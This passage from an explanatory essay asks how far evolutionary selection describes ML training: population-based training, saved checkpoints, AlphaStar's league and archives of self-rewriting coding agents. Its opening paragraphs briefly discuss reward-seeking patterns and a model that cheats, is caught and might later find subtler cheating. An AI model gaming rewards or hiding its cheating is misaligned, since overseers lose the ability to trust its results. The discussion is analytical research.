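Behavior in training can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the essay also considers what else makes a pattern likely, such as habits from earlier training or a bias towards simple solutions. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of one such influence. A pattern that applies to many tasks, such as seeking reward, may gain more than a specialized one if learning on one task carries over to others.

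Cognitive patterns meet at least part of Lewontin's conditions, since they vary and some earn more reward than others. They also tend to persist from one update to the next, but gaining influence is not the same as multiplying. If training doubles the influence of the trash circuit, the network still has one trash circuit, just as a strawberry plant that grows larger may still be one plant.

One could apply the Price equation by counting each surviving pattern as its own descendant and its influence as its share of the population, but influence doesn't divide neatly into shares. Two circuits might back each other up, so that the action changes only if both are disabled. Each would have no influence by itself, although together they control the action. Without a total to divide up, we can't say how much one pattern's gain reduces the others' influence, so the degree of competition between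 them (Godfrey-Smith's α) has no clear value.

Gradient descent also assigns credit differently from a program that copies whole agents, which copies their useless circuits too. Gradient descent estimates how a small change to each weight would have affected the actions that earned the reward, so a useless circuit needn't grow along with a useful one, though it may if the two share weights.

The essay's predictions can still hold, because they don't depend on reproduction. They only require that a pattern's effects on behavior strengthen or weaken that pattern. "Reinforced" would be more accurate than "selected", and the argument would work just as well.

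The essay acknowledges other weaknesses in its predictions. Training can only reward behavior that occurs. If a model gets caught cheating a few times early on, it may stop cheating and never discover a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Which patterns win may then depend on the order of events, and not just on which would earn the most. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the original essay said too little about AIs reflecting on their own motives, which might matter more than anything else.

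Circuits could become a better case of selection if training sometimes built a second version of a circuit elsewhere in the network because of the first, and did this more often for some circuits than for others. Copying is much easier to establish in another example from the original essay, in which many running instances of a model might share a memory where they can all read and write notes. A note that led its readers to write it again would leave offspring we could count, and it could spread without any change to the model's weights.

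## What does population-based training select: weights, hyperparameters or both?

Population-based training copies one agent's weights over another's, and usually copies the hyperparameters too. This copying is easy to observe, but it doesn't show why a particular learning rate spreads through a population. The learning rate may have helped the agents that had it, or it may just have been copied along with good weights.

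### What the computer copies, alters and overwrites

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* breaks the method into five operations, which every agent in the population goes through in parallel:

1. *Step* changes the agent's weights by gradient descent, using its current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval* measures its score. For agents that play games, this is the average reward from their last ten episodes.
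3. *Ready* checks whether the agent has trained for long enough since its last turn, typically 1 to 10 million game steps.
4. *Exploit* compares the agent with others. If it has done badly enough, the computer overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better agent.
5. *Explore* alters the copied hyperparameters. It might multiply each one by 0.8 or 1.2, or draw a new value from the range used at the start.

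The agent then returns to the first operation, and the donor continues training unchanged. The explore step runs only after a copy, so an agent that keeps its weights also keeps its hyperparameters.

An agent's score in a game depends on the moves its weights produce. The learning rate affects the score only by changing the weights, and the effect may come late. Suppose an agent's lineage trained for nine million steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and then for one million at 0.0012. If the agent is copied now, the copy starts from 0.0012, although its weights were trained mostly at 0.001.

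### Copies inherit what their parents learned

An agent's copy inherits whatever its parent has learned, whereas a bodybuilder's children don't inherit their parent's muscles. Such inheritance is called Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* traces it to the principles that organs change through use and disuse and that offspring inherit the changes. Lamarck thought that the environment shapes an animal's habits and that its habits shape its body. Similarly, a game affects which actions earn an agent rewards, gradient descent changes the agent's weights accordingly, and the copy starts with the changed weights.

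An agent's weights are inherited in a Lamarckian way, but its hyperparameters change by something much closer to ordinary mutation. Gradient descent doesn't adjust them, and the explore step changes them at random, whether or not the change will help.

A non-Lamarckian version would give the copy its parent's hyperparameters but untrained weights. This would be far slower, since the copy might need days of training to reach its parent's performance.

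*Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection* points out that inheriting acquired changes can't explain adaptation by itself, because many changes acquired during life, such as losing hair or teeth, are not adaptive. Some writers think Lamarckian inheritance leaves no room for Darwin's theory, and the paper disputes a claim of this kind by the researchers Gabora and Steel.

The same is true of agents, because learning sometimes makes them worse. Selection can still raise a population's average while learning lowers it, as in the earlier example of the four cooperating agents.

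### Copying one part at a time

Copying the weights without the hyperparameters, or the reverse, can show which part matters. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* tested both with populations of 20 agents on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D games. In the table, 100 is human performance, and the agents in the "no copying" column trained independently with randomly chosen hyperparameters.

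| Level | No copying | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe color | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters gave the best average by a wide margin. The paper reports some improvement from copying weights alone, but this holds for only two of the four levels, and the average is slightly lower than with no copying. Copying hyperparameters alone did worst. One likely reason is that a good agent's learning rate suits the stage its own weights have reached, and may not suit the weights of the agent that copies it.

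The averages cover only four levels, so their exact values don't mean much. But if neither part helps on average without the other, we can't divide the 11-point gain between weights and hyperparameters.

A toy problem in the same paper helps explain why the two parts work together. Two workers each have two weights, both starting at 0.9, and their score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squared weights. The best score is 1.2, with both weights at zero. One worker's hyperparameters let it shrink only the first weight, and the other's let it shrink only the second. Training alone, each worker gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. If one copies the other's weights but keeps its own hyperparameters, it can shrink the weight the other could not. Most of the improvement in the toy problem came from copying between workers, and changing the hyperparameters added only a little.

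### Every survivor has the same ancestor

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* includes family trees for two of its experiments, one with agents playing Atari games and one with networks that generate images. In both, the entire final population descended from a single initial member. Several large families survived for a long time before only one remained.

A common ancestor is not strong evidence of selection, because one would eventually appear even if agents were copied at random. Each copy gets its weights from one parent and no new founders are added, so the number of founders with living descendants can fall but never rise. To tell selection from this random drift, we would have to check whether better agents left more copies, or whether one founder's descendants took over faster than they would by chance.

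The trees show how weights are inherited. If the explore step draws a new learning rate at random, the agent still has its parent's weights, but its learning rate isn't inherited from any agent.

The trees also show how scores changed between copying events. Nearly all the image generators scored higher than their parents, but some Atari agents scored far lower than theirs, even late in training.

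### Eight language models with a bad start

The language-model experiment by Xu and colleagues separates the two parts more cleanly. When one of the eight learners finishes an evaluation, the computer compares it with the others at the same amount of computing time. Only the bottom quarter, which is two learners out of eight, can be changed or replaced. What happens to them depends on how far they are behind the best learner:

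- A learner gets a donor's weights if the gap is bigger than both the standard deviation of the scores and 5% of the best score.
- It keeps its weights but gets altered hyperparameters if the gap is smaller than that but bigger than both a tenth of the standard deviation and 2% of the best score.
- Otherwise, it carries on unchanged.

For example, if the best score is 80 and the standard deviation is 3, the two thresholds are 4 points and 1.6 points. A learner in the bottom quarter with a score of 75 would get new weights, one with 77 would get only altered hyperparameters, and one with 79 would not change. These rules are cautious because the validation tests are small and noisy, and because replacing learners too often makes the population less diverse.

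In this method, the losing learner takes all its weights from the donor but keeps about half of its own hyperparameters. A coin toss decides whether each hyperparameter takes the donor's value or keeps the loser's, and the computer may then alter the result.

To see whether this could rescue a bad run, Xu and colleagues started all the learners with poorly chosen hyperparameters, including twice the learning rate of their tuned setup. The learners trained on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. The table gives the average test accuracy of all eight learners over the last fifth of training.

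| Method | Poor start | Tuned start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 40.87% | 75.40% |
| Copying without mutation | 70.07% | 77.73% |
| Copying and mutation | 76.40% | 77.59% |

After the poor start, the independent learners improved for a while and then got much worse. Copying without mutation raised the final average by 29 points. In that version, all eight learners had the same hyperparameters throughout, so selection could not favor some hyperparameters over others. The gain must have come from copying the weights and the optimizer's record of recent updates, both of which the learners had acquired in training.

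Copying raises the average by removing the worst learners, but it can also improve the best result. The learner with the best validation results scored 45.86% on the test without copying and 70.47% with it. After the tuned start, however, copying did little for the best learner and mostly helped the weaker ones.

Mutation added another 6 points after the poor start and nothing after the tuned one, which makes sense if mutation helps only when the hyperparameters can be improved. The population's median learning rate ended at about a quarter of its starting value, although each mutation was equally likely to raise or lower it. That suggests selection for lower learning rates, but with only eight learners, a low rate could also have spread because it happened to accompany good weights.

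The computer could change the temperature used in evaluation, a hyperparameter that could affect the score without changing the weights. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and other tasks, with the temperature fixed. Accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 60.6% in the original run and 49.3% for independent learners, so most of the gain over independent learners didn't depend on changing the temperature.

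### Hyperparameters without inherited weights

The hyperparameters that the Nemotron population found account for some of its gain, but using their final values from the start did not reproduce all of it. Xu and colleagues tested this by combining the final values into one typical set and training eight new learners with it. The new learners did better than those with the original hyperparameters but not as well as the population.

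However, this test leaves out both the copied weights and the changes in hyperparameters during training, which a fixed set can't reproduce. In the main Enigmata run, for example, the learning rate rose early and fell later. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* found that, on DeepMind Lab, its final hyperparameters did not work as well when used throughout training.

A better test is to train new weights with the full sequence of hyperparameters. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) did this for image classification in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. They traced the hyperparameters behind the population's best network and used the same sequence to train a new network from scratch. The new network reached a test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 70.9% for the original. It had slightly more training data, which may explain the difference, but on this task the sequence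 of hyperparameters was clearly enough to match the original without inherited weights.

I don't expect that to hold for most game-playing agents. An agent may stumble on a rewarding behavior that others never try. Copying its weights preserves that behavior, whereas a new agent trained with the same hyperparameters might not find it.

Xu and colleagues also tested mutation without copying, in which learners that fell behind got altered hyperparameters but received nothing from other learners. Average accuracy on Nemotron was 52.2%, about 3 points higher than in independent runs, whereas the full method gained about 11 points. On the harder tests in AppWorld, where models operate everyday applications by writing code, mutation alone gained nothing. Without copying, good hyperparameters can't spread to other learners, and a learner whose weights have deteriorated can't replace them.

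### A limit in which only hyperparameters evolve

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, describe population-based training with equations. Instead of following each agent, they follow $f(t,\theta,h)$, the density of agents that have weights $\theta$ and hyperparameters $h$ at time $t$. It changes according to

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = T_{\mathcal L}[f] + E_{\mathcal F}[f]$$

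The training operator $T_{\mathcal L}$ covers gradient descent. It moves each agent's weights towards a lower training loss $\mathcal L$, with some random noise, and leaves its hyperparameters alone. The selection–mutation operator $E_{\mathcal F}$ covers copying:

$$E_{\mathcal F}[f] = K_\sigma *_h \left(\frac{e^{\mathcal F} f}{\iint e^{\mathcal F} f\,d\theta\,dh}\right) - f$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is an agent's score. The fraction makes higher-scoring agents more likely to be donors. For example, an agent that scores 1 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0. The operator $K_\sigma *_h$ randomly perturbs the copies' hyperparameters, and the term $-f$ removes the agents that the copies replace.

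Training usually involves thousands of gradient steps between copying events. To represent this, Borghi and colleagues multiply the training operator by $1/\varepsilon$ and let $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero. In this limit, training is so fast that an agent's weights settle into an equilibrium before anything is copied. They keep fluctuating, but how often they take each value depends only on the agent's hyperparameters. If $\mu(\theta\mid h)$ is that equilibrium distribution and $\rho(t,h)$ is the density of agents with hyperparameters $h$, then

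$$f(t,\theta,h) = \rho(t,h)\,\mu(\theta\mid h)$$

Only $\rho$ can still evolve. Selection acts on it through an effective fitness, which averages over the weights that each set of hyperparameters tends to produce:

$$\bar{\mathcal F}(h) = \log \int e^{\mathcal F(\theta,h)}\,\mu(\theta\mid h)\,d\theta$$

This average favors hyperparameters with variable results. Suppose one learning rate always produces weights that score 1, while another produces weights that score 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Both have a mean score of 1, but the second has an effective fitness of $\log((1+e^2)/2)$, or about 1.43, because the weights that score 2 gain far more copies than the weights that score 0 lose.

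If selection is weak and mutations are small, the equation for $\rho$ becomes the replicator equation with an extra term for mutation:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = \rho\,(\bar{\mathcal F} - \langle\bar{\mathcal F}\rangle) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta\rho$$

where $\langle\bar{\mathcal F}\rangle$ is the population's average effective fitness and $\sigma$ is the size of the mutations. Unlike the single learner in the last section, this population really does contain members that the computer copies and deletes.

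These results rest on several assumptions:

- The proof that a finite population approaches the first equation assumes very many agents, frequent opportunities for copying, and noise of constant strength in gradient descent. It also assumes that the loss and the score change smoothly enough, and that the score is bounded.
- The equation for $\rho$ assumes that the weights reach equilibrium between copying events.
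- A further theorem says that the population's average hyperparameters will approach the best ones. It assumes that there is a single best set, that the initial population has some density near it, and that selection is strong enough.

In a simple simulation, the hyperparameters followed the predicted limit more closely as the number of training steps between copying events rose from 20 to 100. But Borghi and colleagues acknowledge that real gradient descent may not settle into this kind of equilibrium.

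The language-model results give good reason to doubt that the equilibrium limit applies. At equilibrium, inherited weights don't matter, because training soon erases their effect. If all the agents also had the same hyperparameters, copying would not change their average score. Yet copying under that condition raised accuracy by 29 points on Enigmata, so those learners were clearly far from equilibrium.

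### Why low learning rates win too early

The number of steps between copying events also determines which hyperparameters look good. High learning rates move the weights farther but also make them overshoot.

Suppose an agent has one weight, which starts 10 away from its best value. Each update moves the weight a fraction of the way, set by the learning rate, towards an estimate of that value whose error has a standard deviation of 1. After five updates, an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 is about 0.3 away on average, and one with a rate of 0.1 is about 5.9 away. But in the long run, the noise keeps the first agent's weight fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.23 for the second. An agent that is already close can therefore improve its score quickly by lowering its learning rate.

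That becomes a problem if there is a better solution further away. Agents with high learning rates might eventually find it, but the algorithm will have overwritten them by then. In the image-classification experiment, Dalibard and Jaderberg found that ordinary population-based training lowered the learning rate almost from the start. The resulting sequence of learning rates gave a test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a sequence tuned by hand. Their alternative method, which reached 76.5%, divides the population into groups and, in some of them, selects weights for how fast they improve in further training rather than for their current score.

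Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, call this problem hyperparameter collapse. They distinguish it from diversity collapse, in which repeated copying fills the population with similar agents. They trained simulated robots on five tasks and compared population-based training with random search, in which agents never copy each other. Population-based training was ahead on three of the tasks after 50 million steps, but behind on four after a billion. In a task where a humanoid robot learns to run, some populations got stuck on solutions such as running on one leg.

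To separate the two kinds of collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights. Copying helped on some tasks, but on others the population did worse than agents trained independently. Because the hyperparameters could not collapse, copying weights must have caused the worse results.

Their own method divides 32 agents into four groups that copy at different intervals, from every million steps to every 50 million. Agents in the slower groups have time to show whether a high learning rate pays off. When agents move between groups, the direction matters:

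- If an agent in a slow group beats one in a faster group, the computer copies both its weights and its hyperparameters into the faster group.
- If an agent in a fast group beats one in a slower group, the computer copies only its weights. The hyperparameters come from the best agent in the slower group.

The fast group's weights may be useful, but its low learning rate may have won only because comparisons were frequent. This method beat both ordinary population-based training and random search on all five tasks after a billion steps. On the running task, it scored about 23,800, compared with 16,200 for ordinary population-based training and 17,700 for random search. The method did worse when it always copied hyperparameters along with the weights.

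Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, vary the interval over time instead. When progress slows, their program restarts with a longer interval, giving half the population random weights and the other half shrunken, noisy copies of good ones. It rates an agent's initial hyperparameters by the best score any of its descendants reached, a longer-term test than the next comparison.

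### How Darwinian is it?

A member of the population is a scaffolded reproducer, since the training program does the copying. On Godfrey-Smith's five properties, its weights and hyperparameters deserve different grades:

| Property | Weights | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| H (fidelity) | High: the copy is exact until training changes it | High after a small alteration, but zero for a value drawn afresh |
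| V (variation) | High at first, then often falling as one family takes over | Depends on mutation, and can collapse |
| α (competition) | High: the number of places is fixed | High, though a loser may keep some of its values |
| C (smoothness) | Intermediate: small changes usually have small effects, but copying rules have cut-offs | Intermediate, for the same reason |
| S (intrinsic features) | Fairly high if all agents face the same tasks | Low to intermediate: success depends on the weights they come with |

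H can be high even when copying is inexact. *PopuLoRA* (2026) alters and recombines the weights of language models when it copies them. The offspring returned to roughly their parents' level of reward within 10 to 20 updates, though some of that recovery may have been relearning.

The kind of luck an agent had matters for S. If it scored well because its last ten episodes were easy, its copies won't share the advantage. But they will share a good strategy that the agent happened to discover, because the strategy is now in its weights.

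Population-based training therefore easily meets Lewontin's conditions and has most of the features of a clear case of selection. It is weakest on variation, because populations are small and the descendants of one member tend to take over.

As in the apple-gathering example, the interactor is the running agent. The replicators are its weights and hyperparameters. The 2017 method copies them together, but the later methods show that a program can copy them separately. Selection acts only on weights if all the agents have the same hyperparameters, and only on hyperparameters if training erases every trace of the inherited weights. Most runs meet neither condition, so selection can act on both.

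Weights and hyperparameters also carry different adaptations. Gradient descent builds most of an agent's skill, and copying spreads it. Sequences of hyperparameters are a better example of something built up by selection. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* reports a machine-translation experiment in which the learning rate started low, rose about a thousandfold and then gradually fell, much like the schedule experts had worked out by hand. Each agent had only its current learning rate, so recovering the whole sequence required tracing the agent's ancestors through the saved records.

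## Can a saved checkpoint be a parent, or does it only survive?

Whether a saved checkpoint has offspring depends on what engineers do with it later. They can keep it as the final model, use it as an opponent for agents that are still learning, copy it to start new training, or merge it with other checkpoints.

### Final models and frozen opponents

A company might run its final model on thousands of servers, each with a copy of the weights. These copies are in a literal sense the checkpoint's offspring, but they leave no copies of their own and disappear when the company switches the model off. They are like an animal's skin cells, whereas the stored file is more like its germ line, because developers who want to train the model further will start from that file. If they train their next model from scratch, the checkpoint's line ends, however many people used it.

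The best-known frozen opponents are from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how its agents trained in a "league". The program periodically saved a frozen copy of a learner and kept it in the league as an opponent. This made learners less likely to cycle through the same strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player might by switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The program also matched learners more often against opponents that tended to beat them.

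A strong frozen player therefore played many games but didn't leave more copies. Frozen players were part of the learners' environment. Their moves affected which of a learner's actions earned a reward, much as the speed of wolves affects which deer survive. A learner that adapted to a frozen player learned to beat it but did not inherit its weights.

Another checkpoint in AlphaStar's training did have many offspring. Before the league began, the engineers trained a network to imitate human players. Some of the league's agents, called exploiters, specialized in finding other agents' weaknesses, and the program repeatedly reset exploiters to the imitation network's weights. But the imitation network had no competitors, so its many offspring weren't a result of selection.

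### Checkpoints that reproduce late

In Xu and colleagues' population of language models, saved checkpoints compete with current learners to be parents. The pool of donors contains the three best current learners and up to ten past checkpoints. If ten qualify, the chance that the donor is a past checkpoint is 10 in 13.

Suppose a learner scores 80 after 20 hours of training, then gets much worse and is overwritten. Ten hours later, the best current learner scores 78. The saved checkpoint of the old learner still beats that, so it can become a parent even though the learner that produced it no longer exists. Once a current learner scores above 80, the checkpoint can have no more offspring unless the whole population falls back to its level.

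The computer doesn't retest old records, so luck matters more. A record set by luck keeps its score for good, while a current learner's lucky score lasts only until its next evaluation. The Enigmata experiment has 229 validation puzzles. If a model that solves 76% of such puzzles on average tries each of them once, chance will typically move its score by about 3 points.

### Merging several parents

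The simplest way to merge two checkpoints is to average their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one checkpoint and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the merged model. Changing the weight in either checkpoint would change the merged model, so both are parents.

If a program merges all its checkpoints into one, it erases the differences between them, as evolution strategies do. If it merges many different pairs and keeps all the children, selection can continue, but the variation runs out quickly. Averaging randomly paired parents halves the variance of each weight every round, so after five rounds without new variation, only about 3% of the original variance is left.

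Critics of Darwin raised the same problem in the nineteenth century, when many people thought that offspring blended their parents' traits. Mendel's work helped solve it by showing that parents pass on hereditary factors whole. Xu and colleagues' method passes on hyperparameters in the same way, taking each value whole from either the donor or the losing learner.

Programs can also combine parents by rewriting code. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that contains its prompts, tools and memory. Some coding agents can rewrite that program while the model's weights stay fixed. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system in which an agent proposes several improvements and the system tries each one in a separate copy. A language model then inspects the copies that run properly, picks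 out improvements that fit together and writes them into a single successor. The copies don't have to attempt any test tasks. The agent's success rate on 60 software engineering tasks rose from 60.0% to 85.6%.

(As Ren and colleagues describe it, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also draws on several lineages, by reusing records of what their agents tried. Unlike ELITE, it relies on test results to guide the search.)

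ELITE's copies share a single successor, so whole agents don't differ in how many offspring they leave. The individual improvements do differ in whether they reach the successor. But none of them multiplies, so if this is selection, it works only through survival.

### Is survival enough?

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that selection can act on things that simply last longer than others. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) explains his example of the quaking aspen. A forest of aspens can be one plant, whose trunks all grow from a single root system. The largest groves may cover more than 100 acres. A grove can survive for thousands of years and crowd out other species by growing instead of reproducing. Bouchard also thinks selection can change a grove from within, because some trunks do better than others.

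The biologist Ford Doolittle and colleagues have defended a related view, "it's the song, not the singer". The song could be a process such as the nitrogen cycle. Different microbes carry out its steps at different times, and the cycle lasts as long as some microbes are still carrying them out.

Papale's main objection to Bouchard is that a population whose members never reproduce can only shrink. Differences in survival can explain why one type becomes more common than another, but the population will probably die out before useful changes build up into a new adaptation.

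Copying helps because it gives a useful change more chances to be improved. Suppose a skill requires two changes to an agent's code, one agent already has the first, and any agent has a 1% chance of acquiring the second in its next rewrite. If the agent merely survives, it has a 1% chance of gaining the full skill in that rewrite. If a program makes 50 copies of it, the chance that at least one copy gains the skill is about 39%.

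Papale doesn't conclude that selection needs reproduction in the usual sense, with a line of descent from particular parents to particular offspring. He replaces Lewontin's three conditions with two:

1. Members of the population vary in ways that affect their fitness.
2. The population has a memory, meaning that it retains the effects of past selection.

These are enough for minimal selection, which changes how common each type is. Selection that builds adaptations also needs regeneration, a supply of new members.

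Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints with an average score of 60. At the end, the engineer keeps the best one, which scores 72, and deletes the rest. If we count the survivor as its own descendant, the Price equation gives a selection term of +12. In Papale's terms, this is minimal selection, because there is variation and memory but no regeneration. Godfrey-Smith would call it culling. On either view, the choice produced no better checkpoint, because the one that scored 72 already existed.

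The choice may not have favored better checkpoints. If all 20 were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would still be about 5.6 points above the average.

If the engineer starts several new runs from the chosen checkpoint, picks the best result and repeats the process, the population regenerates and improvements can accumulate. Improvements can also accumulate in a single run without any selection, because gradient descent keeps improving one surviving policy.

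### Archives of agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests changes to coding agents, unlike the theoretical Gödel machine it is partly named after, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The system starts with an archive containing one agent. In each round, it picks parents from the archive, and each writes a modified version of its own code. The system tests these children and adds the ones that work to the archive. The parents stay in the archive too, so an agent from the first round can still have children in the last.

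The agents' code varies, children inherit most of it, and some agents have more children than others, so it meets Lewontin's conditions even though the changes to it are deliberate. The success rate on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, rose from 14.2% for the first agent to 30.7%.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended this system so that agents can also rewrite the instructions they use to improve themselves. Their rule for choosing parents takes two things into account. It first turns agent $i$'s score $\alpha_i$ into a number between 0 and 1:

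$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. It then divides by one plus the number of working children the agent already has, $n_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{1 + n_i}$$

An agent's chance of being the next parent is its weight $w_i$ divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose an archive's founder has one child, A, and A has three children, B, C and D. The three highest scores are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.32, so the midpoint is 0.36.

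| Agent | Score | Children so far | $s_i$ | $w_i$ | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0.20 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.084 | 6% |
| A | 0.40 | 3 | 0.599 | 0.150 | 11% |
| B | 0.36 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36% |
| C | 0.32 | 0 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 29% |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 18% |

A has the highest score but is less likely to be the next parent than any of its children, including D, which scores much lower. If the rule ignored the number of children, A's chance would be 31%. A's three offspring give it the highest realized fitness so far, but they have also lowered its expected number of further offspring, even though its score hasn't changed.

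The original Darwin Gödel Machine separated score from fitness even more sharply, because agents with perfect scores could not be parents. An agent that reached a perfect score would have had an expected fitness of zero from then on.

Other systems vary this rule. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) also counts untested children, which makes it harder for one parent to be chosen most of the time before any results come in. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents during the search.

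Zhang and colleagues tested whether the archive helped by running a version without it. In that version, each new agent replaced its parent and became the next parent, so there was nothing to select between. The table shows median test scores over five runs.

| Task | With archive | Without archive |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.710 | 0.0 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.372 | 0.116 |

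This is good evidence that the archive matters, but it doesn't show that selection accounts for the whole difference. Agents can also read earlier agents' code and results when they decide what to change, so removing the archive probably took away useful information as well as potential parents.

Better changes can improve results even when the selection rule stays the same. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) keeps the rule from *Hyperagents* but adds a program that forecasts how a change will affect each task. If the forecast is worse than the parent's score, the agent revises its change once. The system tests the child and adds it to the archive whatever the forecast was. On coding tasks not used in the search, the median gain over the first agent was 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 without forecasts.

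### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score may still be a poor parent. It might solve coding tasks well but write bad changes to its own code, or further changes might not improve it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) therefore judges agents partly by their descendants. It borrows the idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants, from the biologist Julian Huxley.

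Their measure, clade-metaproductivity, is the score that the best member of an agent's clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = E\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

Here $C(a)$ is agent $a$'s clade at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. This version assumes that the system can tell which member is best. They prove that a system that knew the true value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine under simplifying assumptions, including that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's performance matters.

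The true value is unknown during the search, so the system estimates it as the share of tests passed so far across the whole clade. Suppose agent P passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 3 of 10 and 2 of 10. The estimate for P is 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. Agent Q passes 9 of 20, but its children pass 8 of 10 and 7 of 10, so the estimate for Q is 24 out of 40, or 60%. This rule favors Q, whereas a rule based on the agents' own scores would favor P. It also selects partly at random, so agents whose clades have had few tests still get some turns.

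The estimate correlated with long-term self-improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and at 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures that two earlier systems used to choose parents correlated at between 0.27 and 0.44. The difference is large, though a measure based on descendants has a natural advantage in predicting how well descendants will do.

The gain in final performance was much smaller. The best agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. But the Darwin Gödel Machine used 2.38 times as much computing time. Ren and colleagues found much the same when they compared the two systems on their own 60 tasks, with scores of 88.3% and 86.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine taking about 2.75 times as long.

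The clade estimate may not account for all the time saved. The Huxley–Gödel Machine also tests agents on one task at a time and can stop testing an unpromising agent early, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested more directly whether high-scoring agents make good parents. Each agent in four groups of four produced three children by the same method. In every group, another agent's children improved more on their parent than the highest scorer's children did. Existing selection rules, which use training or validation results, picked the parent whose children improved most 56% to 60% of the time on coding tasks, but only 9% to 18% of the time on banking tasks. Choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time.

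These results are weaker evidence against score-based rules than they seem. *Beneath the Surface* measures how much children improve on their own parent, and a high-scoring parent is harder to improve on. Suppose one parent scores 70 and its children average 72, while another scores 50 and its children average 56. The second parent's children improved more, but an engineer would prefer the first parent's children because they score higher.

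### Is this clade selection?

Some biologists have suggested that selection can act on whole clades. Samir Okasha argued against this in *Does the Concept of "Clade Selection" Make Sense?* (2003). Okasha thinks a unit of selection must be able to reproduce, and that an offspring must be able, in principle, to outlive its parent. A clade includes all its ancestor's descendants by definition, so a new branch is still part of the old clade and can't outlive it. If Okasha is right, the new branch is growth of the old clade rather than its offspring, and clades can't reproduce.

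Bouchard's view is more favorable to clade selection. A clade that gains members is a lot like an aspen grove that grows new trunks, and Bouchard doesn't require the grove to reproduce. But the archive never removes a working agent, so clades don't die out and can differ only in how much they grow.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine copies and modifies one agent's code at a time, and it uses the clade's results to choose that agent. Dairy farmers choose which bulls to breed from in a similar way, using the milk yields of a bull's daughters to estimate his value as a parent. The clade measure is therefore better understood as an estimate of an individual agent's prospects.

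The one real difference from ordinary selection among individuals is that an agent's descendants can affect how many more children it has, because the agent stays in the archive while the system tests them. If two agents have identical code but one's children do better in tests by chance, the system will tend to let that agent reproduce more. This lowers Godfrey-Smith's S, because the difference in reproduction doesn't come from the agents themselves.

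This can also mislead the search. Suppose an agent's great-grandchild acquires a very useful change and has many successful descendants. Their results raise the estimate for every ancestor in the line, but a new child of the original agent would start from the original code, without that change. Zhang and colleagues allow for this when choosing which agents to move to a new kind of task. They judge an agent by how much its descendants improved on it, but give less weight to improvements that took more generations to appear.

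## How can selection between teams be told from selection between their members?

A training program can score a team as a whole and still copy its members one at a time, while another might copy every member of a winning team together. These are different procedures, though an engineer could describe both as selecting teams.

In 1988, the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two kinds of multilevel selection. In the first, biologists count the offspring of a group's members to explain why some types of individual become more common. Groups matter here because an individual may have more offspring in one group than in another. In the second, biologists count the new groups that each group produces to explain why some types of group become more common.

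### Two meanings of group fitness

"Group fitness" therefore has two meanings, as *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha, 2004) explains. In the first kind of selection, a group's fitness is the average or total fitness of its members. In the second, it is the group's expected number of offspring groups.

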